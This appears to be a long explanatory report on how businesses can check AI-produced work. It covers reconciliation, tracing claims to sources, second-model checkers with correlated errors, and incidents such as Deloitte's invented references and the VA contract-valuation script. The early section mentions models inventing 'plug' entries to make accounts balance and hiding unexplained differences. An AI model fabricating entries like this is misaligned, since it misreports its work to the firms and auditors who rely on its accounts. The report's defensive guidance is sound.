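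Penrose tested models from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable month-after-month test of newer ones. Benchek and colleagues reported a test in July 2026, but each of its 160 tasks starts from a company's books at the end of one month, so errors can't build up from one month to the next. On the 61 reconciliation tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the graders' criteria. Across all 160 tasks, no model got more than 2.6% completely right in all eight attempts. The researchers had deliberately kept tasks on which three earlier models did badly, so these scores don't predict how often a model would fail at routine work. Mercor, the company that built the test, also publishes a leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Its top score is 71.5%, but on a set of 100 tasks, so the difference from 59.4% doesn't measure progress.

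A firm can make plugs (entries invented to make the accounts balance) harder to create and easier to spot. The model should not have permission to change the bank file, the orders or the supplier statements. Every entry should carry the number of a document that exists, and the accounting software should reject entries without one. The model can put unexplained differences in a separate account, which a person clears each month. A growing balance in that account shows that unexplained differences are accumulating, which plugs would have hidden.

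### Who should do the comparing

Vendors now offer language models that do the reconciliation. In Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, users give Claude their bank exports and ledger files, and it matches the transactions, flags discrepancies and writes a report. The bank's file is still an independent record, even if Claude also made the ledger entries. But the firm depends on the model to report every difference, and a missed difference looks the same as a match.

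Most reconciliation needs no judgment. A spreadsheet can match payments by amount, date and reference number and give the same result every time. The model can then suggest explanations for the unmatched items, such as one payment that covers three invoices, and a clerk can confirm them.

Models can also report differences that don't exist, and a clerk who received many of these false alarms would soon stop reading them. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) gave models the financial statements of 43 large American companies and a list of relationships to check, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity and whether the closing cash on the cash flow statement equals the cash on the balance sheet. In nine of 14 complete test runs, the model flagged between 95% and 100% of the correct statements as inconsistent.

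One run raised no false alarms and found every planted error when the figures were exact. When Panda rounded the figures, as published accounts do, the same model found 79% of the errors. A capable model can therefore do this job, but a firm would have to test its model on both correct and wrong statements to know whether it was capable enough, which is much more testing than a subtraction in a spreadsheet needs.

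### Tracing a text to its sources

A reader can check a model-written report or letter against records that existed before the model wrote it, even though the text has no debits and credits to reconcile. Accountants already expect to be able to check figures this way. Stalick (2026) argues in *Why Generic AI Still Falls Short in Accounting* that accounting works only if people can trace every figure back, reproduce it and defend it to a client, a board or a regulator.

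Suppose a model drafts this sentence for the invoice firm's monthly report: "Supplier costs rose 12% to $448,000 in March, mainly because of freight." It contains three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs were $448,000 | March total in the ledger | Compare the figures |
| They rose 12% | February total of $400,000 | Divide 448,000 by 400,000 |
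| Freight was the main cause | Freight rose $30,000 of the $48,000 increase | Compare the change in each category |

The claim about freight is the easiest to miss because it contains no number, so a reviewer who checked only the figures would miss it. Splitting each sentence into claims before looking for evidence makes unchecked claims visible.

The model can help prepare for the check by listing the claims and giving, for each one, a document, a page and the exact words or cell meant to support it. Software can then search the document for those words, which exposes invented quotations and sources with little effort. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The wrong citations that Tumpati and colleagues counted had the right amounts and named real documents. Their results also suggest that giving the model a few relevant documents improves its citations more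 than telling it to cite carefully.

Tracing the 60 claims in a report at two minutes each takes two hours and costs $60 at the clerk's wage. That is little to spend on a report to a bank, but a lot for an internal note that nobody will act on. If time is short, the reviewer could start with the claims that will inform a decision, and with names, dates and amounts, which are quick to compare.

Checking each statement in a text against its sources can't show what the text leaves out. If the model omits a large customer's unpaid bill from a report on cash flow, every sentence in the report may still be well supported. To find the omission, somebody has to start from the records, for example by listing the ten largest unpaid bills and looking for each one in the report.

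The sources also have to be independent of the text and of each other. Two news articles that repeat the same press release count as one source. A summary the model wrote last month is not evidence for what it writes this month, even if someone has filed it as a company record.

Even perfect tracing can't correct a mistake in the source. The monthly report's figure for reclaimable tax can match the ledger to the cent and still be wrong if it includes 50 foreign invoices with the wrong code. To find the error, the person tracing the figure would have to go beyond the ledger and check the invoices and the tax rules.

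## Using a second model to check the first

Some outputs, such as replies to customers, can't be reconciled because there is no outside record to compare them with. A second language model can check almost any output. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that UK business leaders are using one AI to fact-check another, although they know that AI makes mistakes. In a survey by the research company GWI, 81% of these leaders said AI was an everyday tool, and 56% had based a major decision on AI output that proved wrong or misleading. They reported delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%) as a result.

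The 56% figure includes anyone who made at least one bad decision, and it doesn't show whether a second model had checked the output first. It is evidence that wrong outputs reach important decisions, but not that cross-checking fails.

### Asking again, comparing and grading

The simplest second-model check is to ask the same model again. This can expose errors that change from one attempt to the next, but not errors the model repeats, such as using the same wrong tax code each time.

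The second attempt should at least take place in a new conversation. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), planted five errors in each, and compared ten ways of having a model review them. A repeat review by Claude in the conversation where it had written the piece scored lowest.

A firm can also have models from two vendors read each invoice separately and then compare their entries. An error gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer. This is unlikely for amounts, because models can misread a figure in many different ways, but much more likely for tax codes, which come from a short list.

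For letters and replies, one model can grade another's work against written criteria, such as the short list of facts used as the reference answer in a fixed test case. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Someone still has to anticipate what could go wrong and include it in the criteria.

### From 150 errors to 15, or to 60

Suppose the invoice firm adds a checker, and a clerk corrects every error it flags. If the checker misses 10% of each kind of error, the 150 monthly errors fall to 15. But if it makes the same mistake on foreign invoices as the first model, it approves all 50 wrong tax codes. It still catches 90 of the 100 misread amounts, so 60 errors remain.

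More checkers don't solve this problem if they all share the misunderstanding.

| Checkers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if all share the tax-code mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 15 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 50.1 |

The firm can't tell from the checker's flags which column applies. It would see 135 correct flags in one case and 90 in the other, but it doesn't know how many errors there were. It may also trust the 50 wrong codes more, because two models have now agreed on them.

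### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical systems more reliable, some had several people write the same program separately, ran all the versions at once and accepted the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

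Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable, with 23 of them succeeding on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

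About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer, working separately, allowed for only one of those angles. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a gap in the programmers' understanding of geometry, not to the specification.

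The result comes from a single programming problem. Knight and Leveson conclude that several versions together may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, but they don't conclude that the method is useless.

### How often language models share mistakes

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

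Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, scoring other models' answers against its own. Wrong answers that a model shared with the judge counted as correct, so scores were too high for models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If two models each err on 8% of pairs, independent errors would coincide on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%, so the second model would repeat roughly six in ten of the first model's mistakes.

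Some of those shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake. The experiment doesn't show why the errors coincide.

Hossain and colleagues express the overlap as a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number is

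n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine older models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, which people often disagree about. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

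Voting among several models is often no more accurate than using the best one alone. In Kohli's main test, the panel got 72.0% right and its best member 71.8%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains that if every model gets an item wrong, no vote or choice among their answers can get it right. On one set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on the same 17, so no combination of their answers could be right on more than 94.8%. At the invoice firm, the shared tax-code mistake alone would limit any group of models to 99.5%.

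Models may be particularly prone to making the same mistakes about local rules. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a firm could not have known which model to believe.

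### The case for a second model

A second model still catches many random errors at very little cost. The British government's Consult tool, for example, sorted consultation responses for about half a penny each. Suppose that checking an invoice costs one cent, or $100 a month for all 10,000. The checker finds 90 of the misread amounts but none of the wrong tax codes, and it wrongly flags 2% of the 9,850 correct invoices, or 197. A clerk settles the 287 flags at $1 each, which brings the total to $387, or $4.30 for each error found. Full review costs about $95 for each error found.

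The clerk is also less likely to stop expecting errors, because nearly a third of the flagged invoices contain one, compared with one in 67 of all invoices. A model doesn't tire and can work overnight.

The extra processing time can matter more for longer work than for invoices. *DTScribe* (2026) describes a system that writes reports about digital twins, which are computer models of physical equipment. Adding a judge raised processing time from 318 to 905 seconds and improved average accuracy by only about 2%. The paper recommends against using a judge where speed matters.

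### Model checkers against people and each other

A checker can be very good at catching errors and still create a lot of work by rejecting correct outputs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model was given the official answers to legal questions and graded other answers to them, which two of the researchers also rated. The model rejected 97% of the answers the researchers considered wrong, but also 15% of those they considered right, often because an answer was accurate but incomplete. At that rate, the invoice firm's checker would flag about 1,480 correct invoices a month, and each error found would cost about $18.50.

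*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) tested a checker on data that a model had extracted from research articles. The checker read the source article for each record, and people who also read the articles agreed with its verdict on 96 of 112 records. Both the checker and a simpler automatic grader had accepted 49 of the records, and the people found all 49 correct. However, a sample of that size can rule out only error rates above about 6%.

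*From Prompt to Variable* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol judge records that a model had extracted from company filings. Both rejected all 90 records that contained a planted defect. They agreed much less about records without planted defects. Of 60 that Claude had already accepted twice, Claude accepted 57 again and GPT accepted 42. The comparison favors Claude because it used records Claude had already accepted, and some of GPT's 18 rejections may have been right. Even so, a firm that had tested the two models only on planted defects would have expected them to behave alike.

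A second model is more likely to miss harder errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on financial documents containing errors that financial experts had annotated and verified. Every model did worse when finding the error required complex financial reasoning.

### Giving the checker its own evidence

The second model needs the invoice as well as the first model's entry. Without the invoice, it can check whether the entry looks plausible, but not whether it matches the invoice. To check the tax code, it also needs the tax rule, taken from the tax authority's guidance rather than from the first model's instructions, which may have caused the mistake.

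Supplying the rule may not be enough if the checker also sees how the first model reached its answer. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. Two programs built on different technology each counted 932 objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not. The correct number was about 220, but both programs used the same faulty interpretation of one catalogue's status codes. For instance, that catalogue ended its record of Gemini 8 when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing, and the programs treated these events as a contradiction.

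Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for a second way to compute the count, usually specifying that it be independent. In 72 of 75 attempts, the new program also produced 932. The models had the catalogue's own definitions of the codes in 30 of the 75 attempts, and 29 of those still produced 932. The test covered only one task and one vendor's models. By contrast, the models that Wu and Xiao tested did much better on made-up company vocabularies once they had the missing definitions. One likely reason is that Rovai's models were shown a faulty method and copied it.

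The invoice firm should therefore give the checker the invoice and the rule but withhold the first model's entry. The checker makes its own entry, and a spreadsheet compares the two.

A narrow question is also safer than a general one. "Is this entry correct?" leaves the checker to decide what to examine. The firm could instead ask only which country the supplier's address is in, and let a formula compare the answer with the tax code. The checker then doesn't need to know any tax law. If a reliable record already contains the answer, the firm doesn't need a second model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether models notice that a cited clause is no longer in force. Its benchmark is a simple lookup that flags exactly the clauses the record marks as replaced.

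### Choosing and testing the checker

The evidence for using another vendor's model is mixed. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Reviewers from other vendors did better than Claude on the tutorials, although Claude had the highest score on code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had no advantage over Claude checking its own work. The texts were in Korean, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors but nobody checked the matches by hand, so the percentages are rough.

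Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from using models from different vendors. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one with public weights. But the small models made many more mistakes, and panels that combined them with leading models did no better than the best three-model panel on the same questions. A firm that wants an independent checker therefore can't simply buy the cheapest model.

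Two products from different suppliers may run on the same model, so the firm should ask each supplier which model its product uses and ask to be told when that model changes.

The best way to choose a checker is to measure what share of known errors each candidate catches, separately for each kind of error. Suppose the firm gives a checker 20 entries with misread amounts, 20 with wrong tax codes and 100 correct ones. If the checker flags 18 of the misread amounts, none of the wrong codes and two of the correct entries, the firm knows it can help with amounts but someone else has to check the codes. The test is small, so the true catch rate for amounts could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

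Planted errors may be too easy to catch, as the 90 defects in *From Prompt to Variable* seem to have been. The firm should also include in the test real mistakes that the first model made in its dual run or that later spot checks found, since a similar model is most likely to repeat those. The firm should rerun the test whenever either model changes, because an update to one can make its errors more like the other's.

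## How unchecked errors become systematic and stay silent

If the invoice firm's model, its reviewer and its second model all lack the tax rule for foreign suppliers, the wrong code passes every check. The model assigns it to about 50 more invoices each month until somebody notices. In the best-documented real cases, errors lasted from several weeks to about six months, and outsiders often noticed them first.

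### From 50 wrong codes to 450

The number of wrong items that build up before anyone notices is the exposure:

exposure = items affected per month × months until detection

Suppose the firm starts using the model in April, and its outside accountant notices the wrong tax codes at the end of December. At 50 errors a month for nine months, 450 wrong codes would already have gone into the firm's tax figures. The model's overall accuracy would have stayed at about 98.5% the whole time, so nobody would have seen a drop.

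The firm can't easily change how many foreign invoices arrive, but its checks affect how soon someone notices an error. The averages below assume that someone who knows the tax rule does the check at the end of each month.

| Monthly check | Average months until detection | Wrong codes by then |
|---|---|---|
| One foreign invoice | 1 | 50 |
| 300 random invoices | 1.3 | 64 |
| 50 random invoices | 4.5 | 226 |
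| None, until the accountant notices | 9 | 450 |

Bad luck can make the delay much longer than average. With a random sample of 50 invoices each month, there is a 10% chance of drawing no foreign invoice for nine months in a row.

Errors also keep accumulating after someone notices the problem, until somebody changes the model's instructions, so another month's delay would raise the total from 450 to 500. The formula applies to a steady flow of work. When an organization runs a model once over a large batch, all the errors exist on the first day, and the delay affects how many decisions people base on them.

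### Misread contract values at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In February 2025, a presidential order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script to narrow the list. He had no formal training in AI and finished the first version on his second day, according to the investigative news organization ProPublica. The script sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract to an older OpenAI model, which extracted details such as the total value. In a second pass, the model classified each contract as "munchable" or not, where "munchable" meant that the VA could cancel it.

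Lavingia and the VA's press secretary both told ProPublica that VA staff reviewed everything on the list before deciding which contracts to cut.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the script had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. Neither problem explains why so many contracts received the same figure.

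ProPublica published its findings on June 6, 2025, about 11 weeks after Lavingia wrote the script. Its reporters had obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and shown them to half a dozen experts. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values, so they may have noticed the errors first, but it isn't clear when.

Reconciling the wrong values with USASpending, a public database that already contained accurate ones, would have caught them. Sorting the list by value would also have worked, by putting about 1,100 identical figures next to each other. A reviewer who looked at one contract at a time would have seen only one believable number.

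The "munchable" labels were harder to check, because no database lists the contracts a hospital can do without. One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model found none of the details it was supposed to extract from this contract, but labelled it munchable anyway. A few test cases from people who run hospitals would probably have exposed this kind of mistake, as would a rule that sent any contract with missing details to a person.

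ProPublica also found that the only clarifications in the instructions that responded to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. None dealt with contracts it had flagged wrongly, so each round of corrections made the model more likely to flag too many. Lavingia recalled that one set of clarifications probably followed a complaint from a DOGE colleague that the script wasn't aggressive enough.

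The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. But the VA disclosed little about its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a wrong value or label caused any of the cancellations. ProPublica also reported that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

### Recruits sent to the wrong training course

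In the fall of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to sort recruits by their résumés. Recruits with law enforcement experience took a four-week online course, and the rest were supposed to spend eight weeks at a training center in Georgia. The tool assigned everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" to the short course, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, which relays an NBC News report based on two anonymous officials. These recruits included compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers.

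Neither official described any check on the tool's decisions before the error came to light. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* reports that ICE found the error more than a month into a recruitment surge and began reviewing résumés by hand. The press reports don't identify the tool. It may have been a simple keyword filter rather than a language model, but a language model with a vague instruction could make the same mistake.

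Accounts of the damage differ. The officials said the tool had classified most new applicants as law enforcement officers, though many of them had no such experience. They didn't know how many recruits had missed the longer course. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, told The Daily Beast that the error affected about 200 of 12,000 hires, and that those 200 then reported for full training. It also said nobody had gone on enforcement duty without proper training. The officials were anonymous, and DHS had an interest in playing down the error, so the true number is uncertain.

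One fixed test case, a résumé from a compliance officer, would have exposed the fault before launch. A spot check could also have found it. Even if DHS's lower figure is right, a random sample of 50 hires would have had a 57% chance of including at least one of the 200. The chance would have been higher if the reviewer had sampled only recruits on the short course, where all the mistakes were.

### CNET's finance articles

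Errors also got past a full review at CNET, a technology news site. In late 2022, it began publishing short personal finance explainers written with the help of an in-house AI tool, and editors were responsible for checking each one. Yet one article, Vice reported, said that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% compound interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when the correct figure is $300.

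CNET's AI-written articles had been running for about two months when another news outlet, Futurism, found errors in one of them, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. CNET then audited all 77 articles and corrected 41. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that a small number needed substantial corrections, while others had minor faults such as incomplete company names. CNET also replaced some phrases that weren't original.

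The editors may have fixed other errors before publication, so these figures don't give their catch rate. But if a second editor had carefully reread five of the articles, picked at random, there was a 98% chance that at least one would have needed correcting. The editor would have had to sample only the AI articles. MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected* puts them at 1% of total content, so a random sample of everything CNET published would probably have included none.

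### A chatbot's wrong answer, and who was liable

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on the same website that stated the opposite. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that Moffatt learned of the mistake from the airline's employees.

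It isn't clear how long the chatbot had been giving this answer or how many other customers received it. A customer who accepted the airline's refusal would not appear in any public document. Someone could have caught the error with one fixed test case, by asking the chatbot whether a customer can claim the fare after travelling and comparing the answer with the policy page.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. In a passage quoted by Law360, the tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, a defense it rejected. According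 to Business Law Today's summary of the ruling, it didn't matter that the correct policy was one click away, because a customer can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another.

The decision has limited legal weight because it comes from a tribunal, not a court, and applies one province's law. The chatbot may also have used older technology than a language model, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month. But the tribunal's reasoning concerned what a company tells its customers, not the software it uses. A firm without AI specialists should therefore not expect to escape responsibility by saying that a model wrote the answer or that a vendor supplied the chatbot.

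One such payment is small, but a systematic error can produce many. If 50 customers a month had relied on the same wrong answer for nine months and each had won about C$650, the airline would have owed about C$293,000. Few customers would go to a tribunal over that amount, so a company would probably pay much less than its customers lost.

### Invented references in consultants' reports

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte later explained that its staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations.

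According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two letters don't show whether reviewers read the references and overlooked the mistakes or skipped part of the review.

The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited a nonexistent book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford on five pages. It also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a judge. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Crawford's university, spotted the book because he had never heard of it and the title was outside Crawford's field, according to Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025). On August 22, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references. Finance officials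 also learned of the errors from the media, according to a press release from the Australian Greens, a political party, titled *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

Searching a library catalogue for each title would have caught the invented works. Deloitte's staff also had an easier check. They had given the AI tool a complete list of sources along with the draft citations, so if that list was accurate, comparing the finished references with it would have shown which ones the tool had added or changed.

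One of the wrong references would have taken more effort to check. It gave a real author, Terry Carney, and a real issue of a law journal, but the wrong title for his article. In a message included in correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the journalist also questioned how the report had used the article, which somebody would have had to read to settle the question.

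The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment, A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. It argued that the payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on disclosing AI use to clients. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. A supplier that doesn't check a model's output can therefore owe money under its contract even if its conclusions are sound.

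Errors in a report by the Canadian arm of another consulting firm, EY, lasted longer. In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty programs, which its consultants used to promote their cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin. The report named three employees as authors, but EY has not described what checks they made. About six months later, on May 14, 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero published an investigation in which it judged 16 of the report's 27 references to be AI hallucinations, as Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports. EY withdrew the report and told Information Age that it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

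GPTZero sells a tool that looks for false references, so it benefits from finding them. But anyone can repeat most of its checks. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that almost all the web addresses were broken or fake, so clicking the links before publication would have revealed the problem.

The EY report's table of sources listed a 2022 McKinsey study that doesn't exist. GPTZero found the same entry in a financial technology blog post from six months earlier, so the invented source may not have come from EY's own use of AI. A reviewer who searched for the study and found the blog post might have taken it as confirmation that the study was real.

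### Why outsiders find some errors and not others

Anyone who has a document can check whether the sources it cites exist. Rudge needed only Deloitte's report and his knowledge of a colleague's work, and GPTZero needed only EY's report and a web browser.

To notice that a recruit is on the wrong training course, someone must see the résumé and the tool's decision, and know the rule for assigning courses. Few people outside ICE could have done that. Outsiders could examine the VA's contract values only because a source gave reporters the code and the flagged contracts. At the invoice firm, an outsider would need the ledger, the invoices and knowledge of tax law.

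A wrong classification also looks more normal than an invented source. Someone who searches for a nonexistent book finds nothing and has reason to suspect an error. The domestic tax code is real and correct for 9,950 of the firm's invoices each month, so it doesn't look odd on the other 50.

The two kinds of error can share causes. Deloitte's false references probably came from a single formatting step, and the same invented book appeared five times. Each false reference gave readers another chance to notice the problem, but repeating a wrong tax code in a ledger that no outsider sees doesn't make it any easier to catch.

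### Testing six conditions for silence

Six conditions might keep a repeated error silent: the model's mistakes share a cause, the output looks plausible, no independent record exists, nobody affected can complain, later steps reuse the output, and the organization relaxes its checks after early success. The three cases where a system handled many items or customers give stronger evidence for some of these conditions than for others.

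| Proposed condition | VA contract values | ICE recruits | Air Canada's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Holds | Holds | Probably holds |
| Plausible output | Holds for each contract, not for the list | Holds | Holds |
| No independent record | Fails, a public database existed | Fails, work histories existed | Fails, the policy page existed |
| Nobody affected can complain | Partly holds | Largely holds | Fails, a customer complained |
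| Later steps reuse the output | Holds | Holds | No sign of it |
| Checks relaxed after early success | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

A shared cause explains why an error repeats, but not why it goes unnoticed. Repetition can even make an error easier to see. Anyone who looked at the whole list of the 1,100 contracts could have noticed that they all had the same value, whereas scattered misreadings would have left no pattern.

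How plausible an output seems depends on what the reader knows and how much of the work they see. Deloitte's staff did not catch the invented book, but its title sounded preposterous to Rudge. A firm is more likely to catch errors if the person who knows a subject best looks at outputs in groups, such as all the foreign invoices on one screen.

The third condition doesn't fit any of the cases, because an independent record existed every time. The errors in the published documents could also have been caught by searching library catalogues for Deloitte's invented book and checking CNET's interest figure with a calculator. The errors lasted because people checked the outputs too late or not at all.

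The condition may still be right, because an error that contradicts no record is less likely to be discovered and become a known case. The cases do show that a record gives no protection unless somebody uses it. The invoice firm's supplier file already lists each supplier's country, but the tax codes will stay wrong until someone compares them with the file.

Complaints depend on whether the people affected can see the error and have a reason to object. Moffatt lost money and heard two contradictory answers from the same company. A recruit who got a shorter course had less reason to object and might not have known the rule. VA contractors had a strong reason to complain, and some wrote to Lavingia after he posted the code online. But they would not normally have seen the value the model recorded for their contract.

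Reusing an output spreads its errors and can weaken later checks. An Australian newspaper article that cited EY's report ran in more than 60 papers, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated claims from the report. Someone checking one of those claims with a second model might have received an answer based on the report itself. The invoice firm would have the same problem if it gave the model last month's entries as examples, because the wrong codes would become part of the model's instructions.

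Time pressure at launch fits the VA and ICE cases better than growing complacency does. At the VA, Lavingia had a 30-day deadline, and ICE had orders to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. None of the cases, these two included, shows an organization relaxing its checks after a good start.

Reviewers growing less careful could still matter in ordinary businesses. Experiments suggest that people miss more errors when errors are rare, and after one trial of its Consult tool, the British government announced that officials would stop reviewing every response. No published error has followed from that decision. But a clerk who gradually stops checking closely would be unlikely to leave a trace that a journalist could report, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

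Two conditions best explain the delays. Nobody compared the outputs with an independent record, and the people affected either could not see the error or had little reason to object. Both conditions apply to the invoice firm's tax codes, but not to most of its misread amounts, because an underpaid supplier will usually contact the firm.

### What incident collections can't show

Several organizations collect reports of AI failures, but the number of entries can't show how often unchecked output goes wrong. The collections contain only errors that somebody found and made public, and they don't record how many outputs were correct.

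The number of known cases of an error is the true number multiplied by the share that surfaces. Suppose 1,000 organizations publish an invented reference and another 1,000 misclassify their own records. If 30% of the invented references and 1% of the misclassifications surface, a collection of known cases will contain 300 invented references and 10 misclassifications. Invented references will look 30 times as common, although both errors happened equally often.

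Who is looking also affects the count. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It appeared in June 2026, eight months after the KPMG report it concerns, because that is when GPTZero's investigation brought the matter to light. GPTZero had judged only five of the report's 45 citations to be accurate. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) followed in July and concerns four reports published between 2024 and 2026. GPTZero had flagged those errors too. (The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated and does not treat them as its official view.)

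GPTZero built an automated system to search public reports from major consulting firms, and it publishes its findings one report at a time. A cluster of cases in 2026 may therefore reflect when GPTZero started looking rather than when consultants started making mistakes. AB, a magazine for accountants, counted four major scandals over Big Four reports within a year. Nobody can calculate a rate from those four scandals without knowing how many reports GPTZero and others examined and found to be sound. A small firm's internal report would rarely attract such an investigation.

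The delays in known cases are also misleadingly short. An error that nobody has found yet has no detection date, so it can't be included in the average. If half of all silent errors surface within six months and the rest last for years, a one-year-old collection of cases will contain mostly short delays. The seven weeks that passed before a journalist questioned Deloitte's report are therefore not a safe value for "months until detection" in the exposure formula.

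Surveys that ask whether errors reached outsiders also miss undiscovered errors. CNET's audit comes closer to measuring an error rate because it covered all 77 articles, including those that nobody had complained about. But the 53% figure includes vague wording as well as serious mistakes, and it applies to one tool that CNET was using in early 2023.
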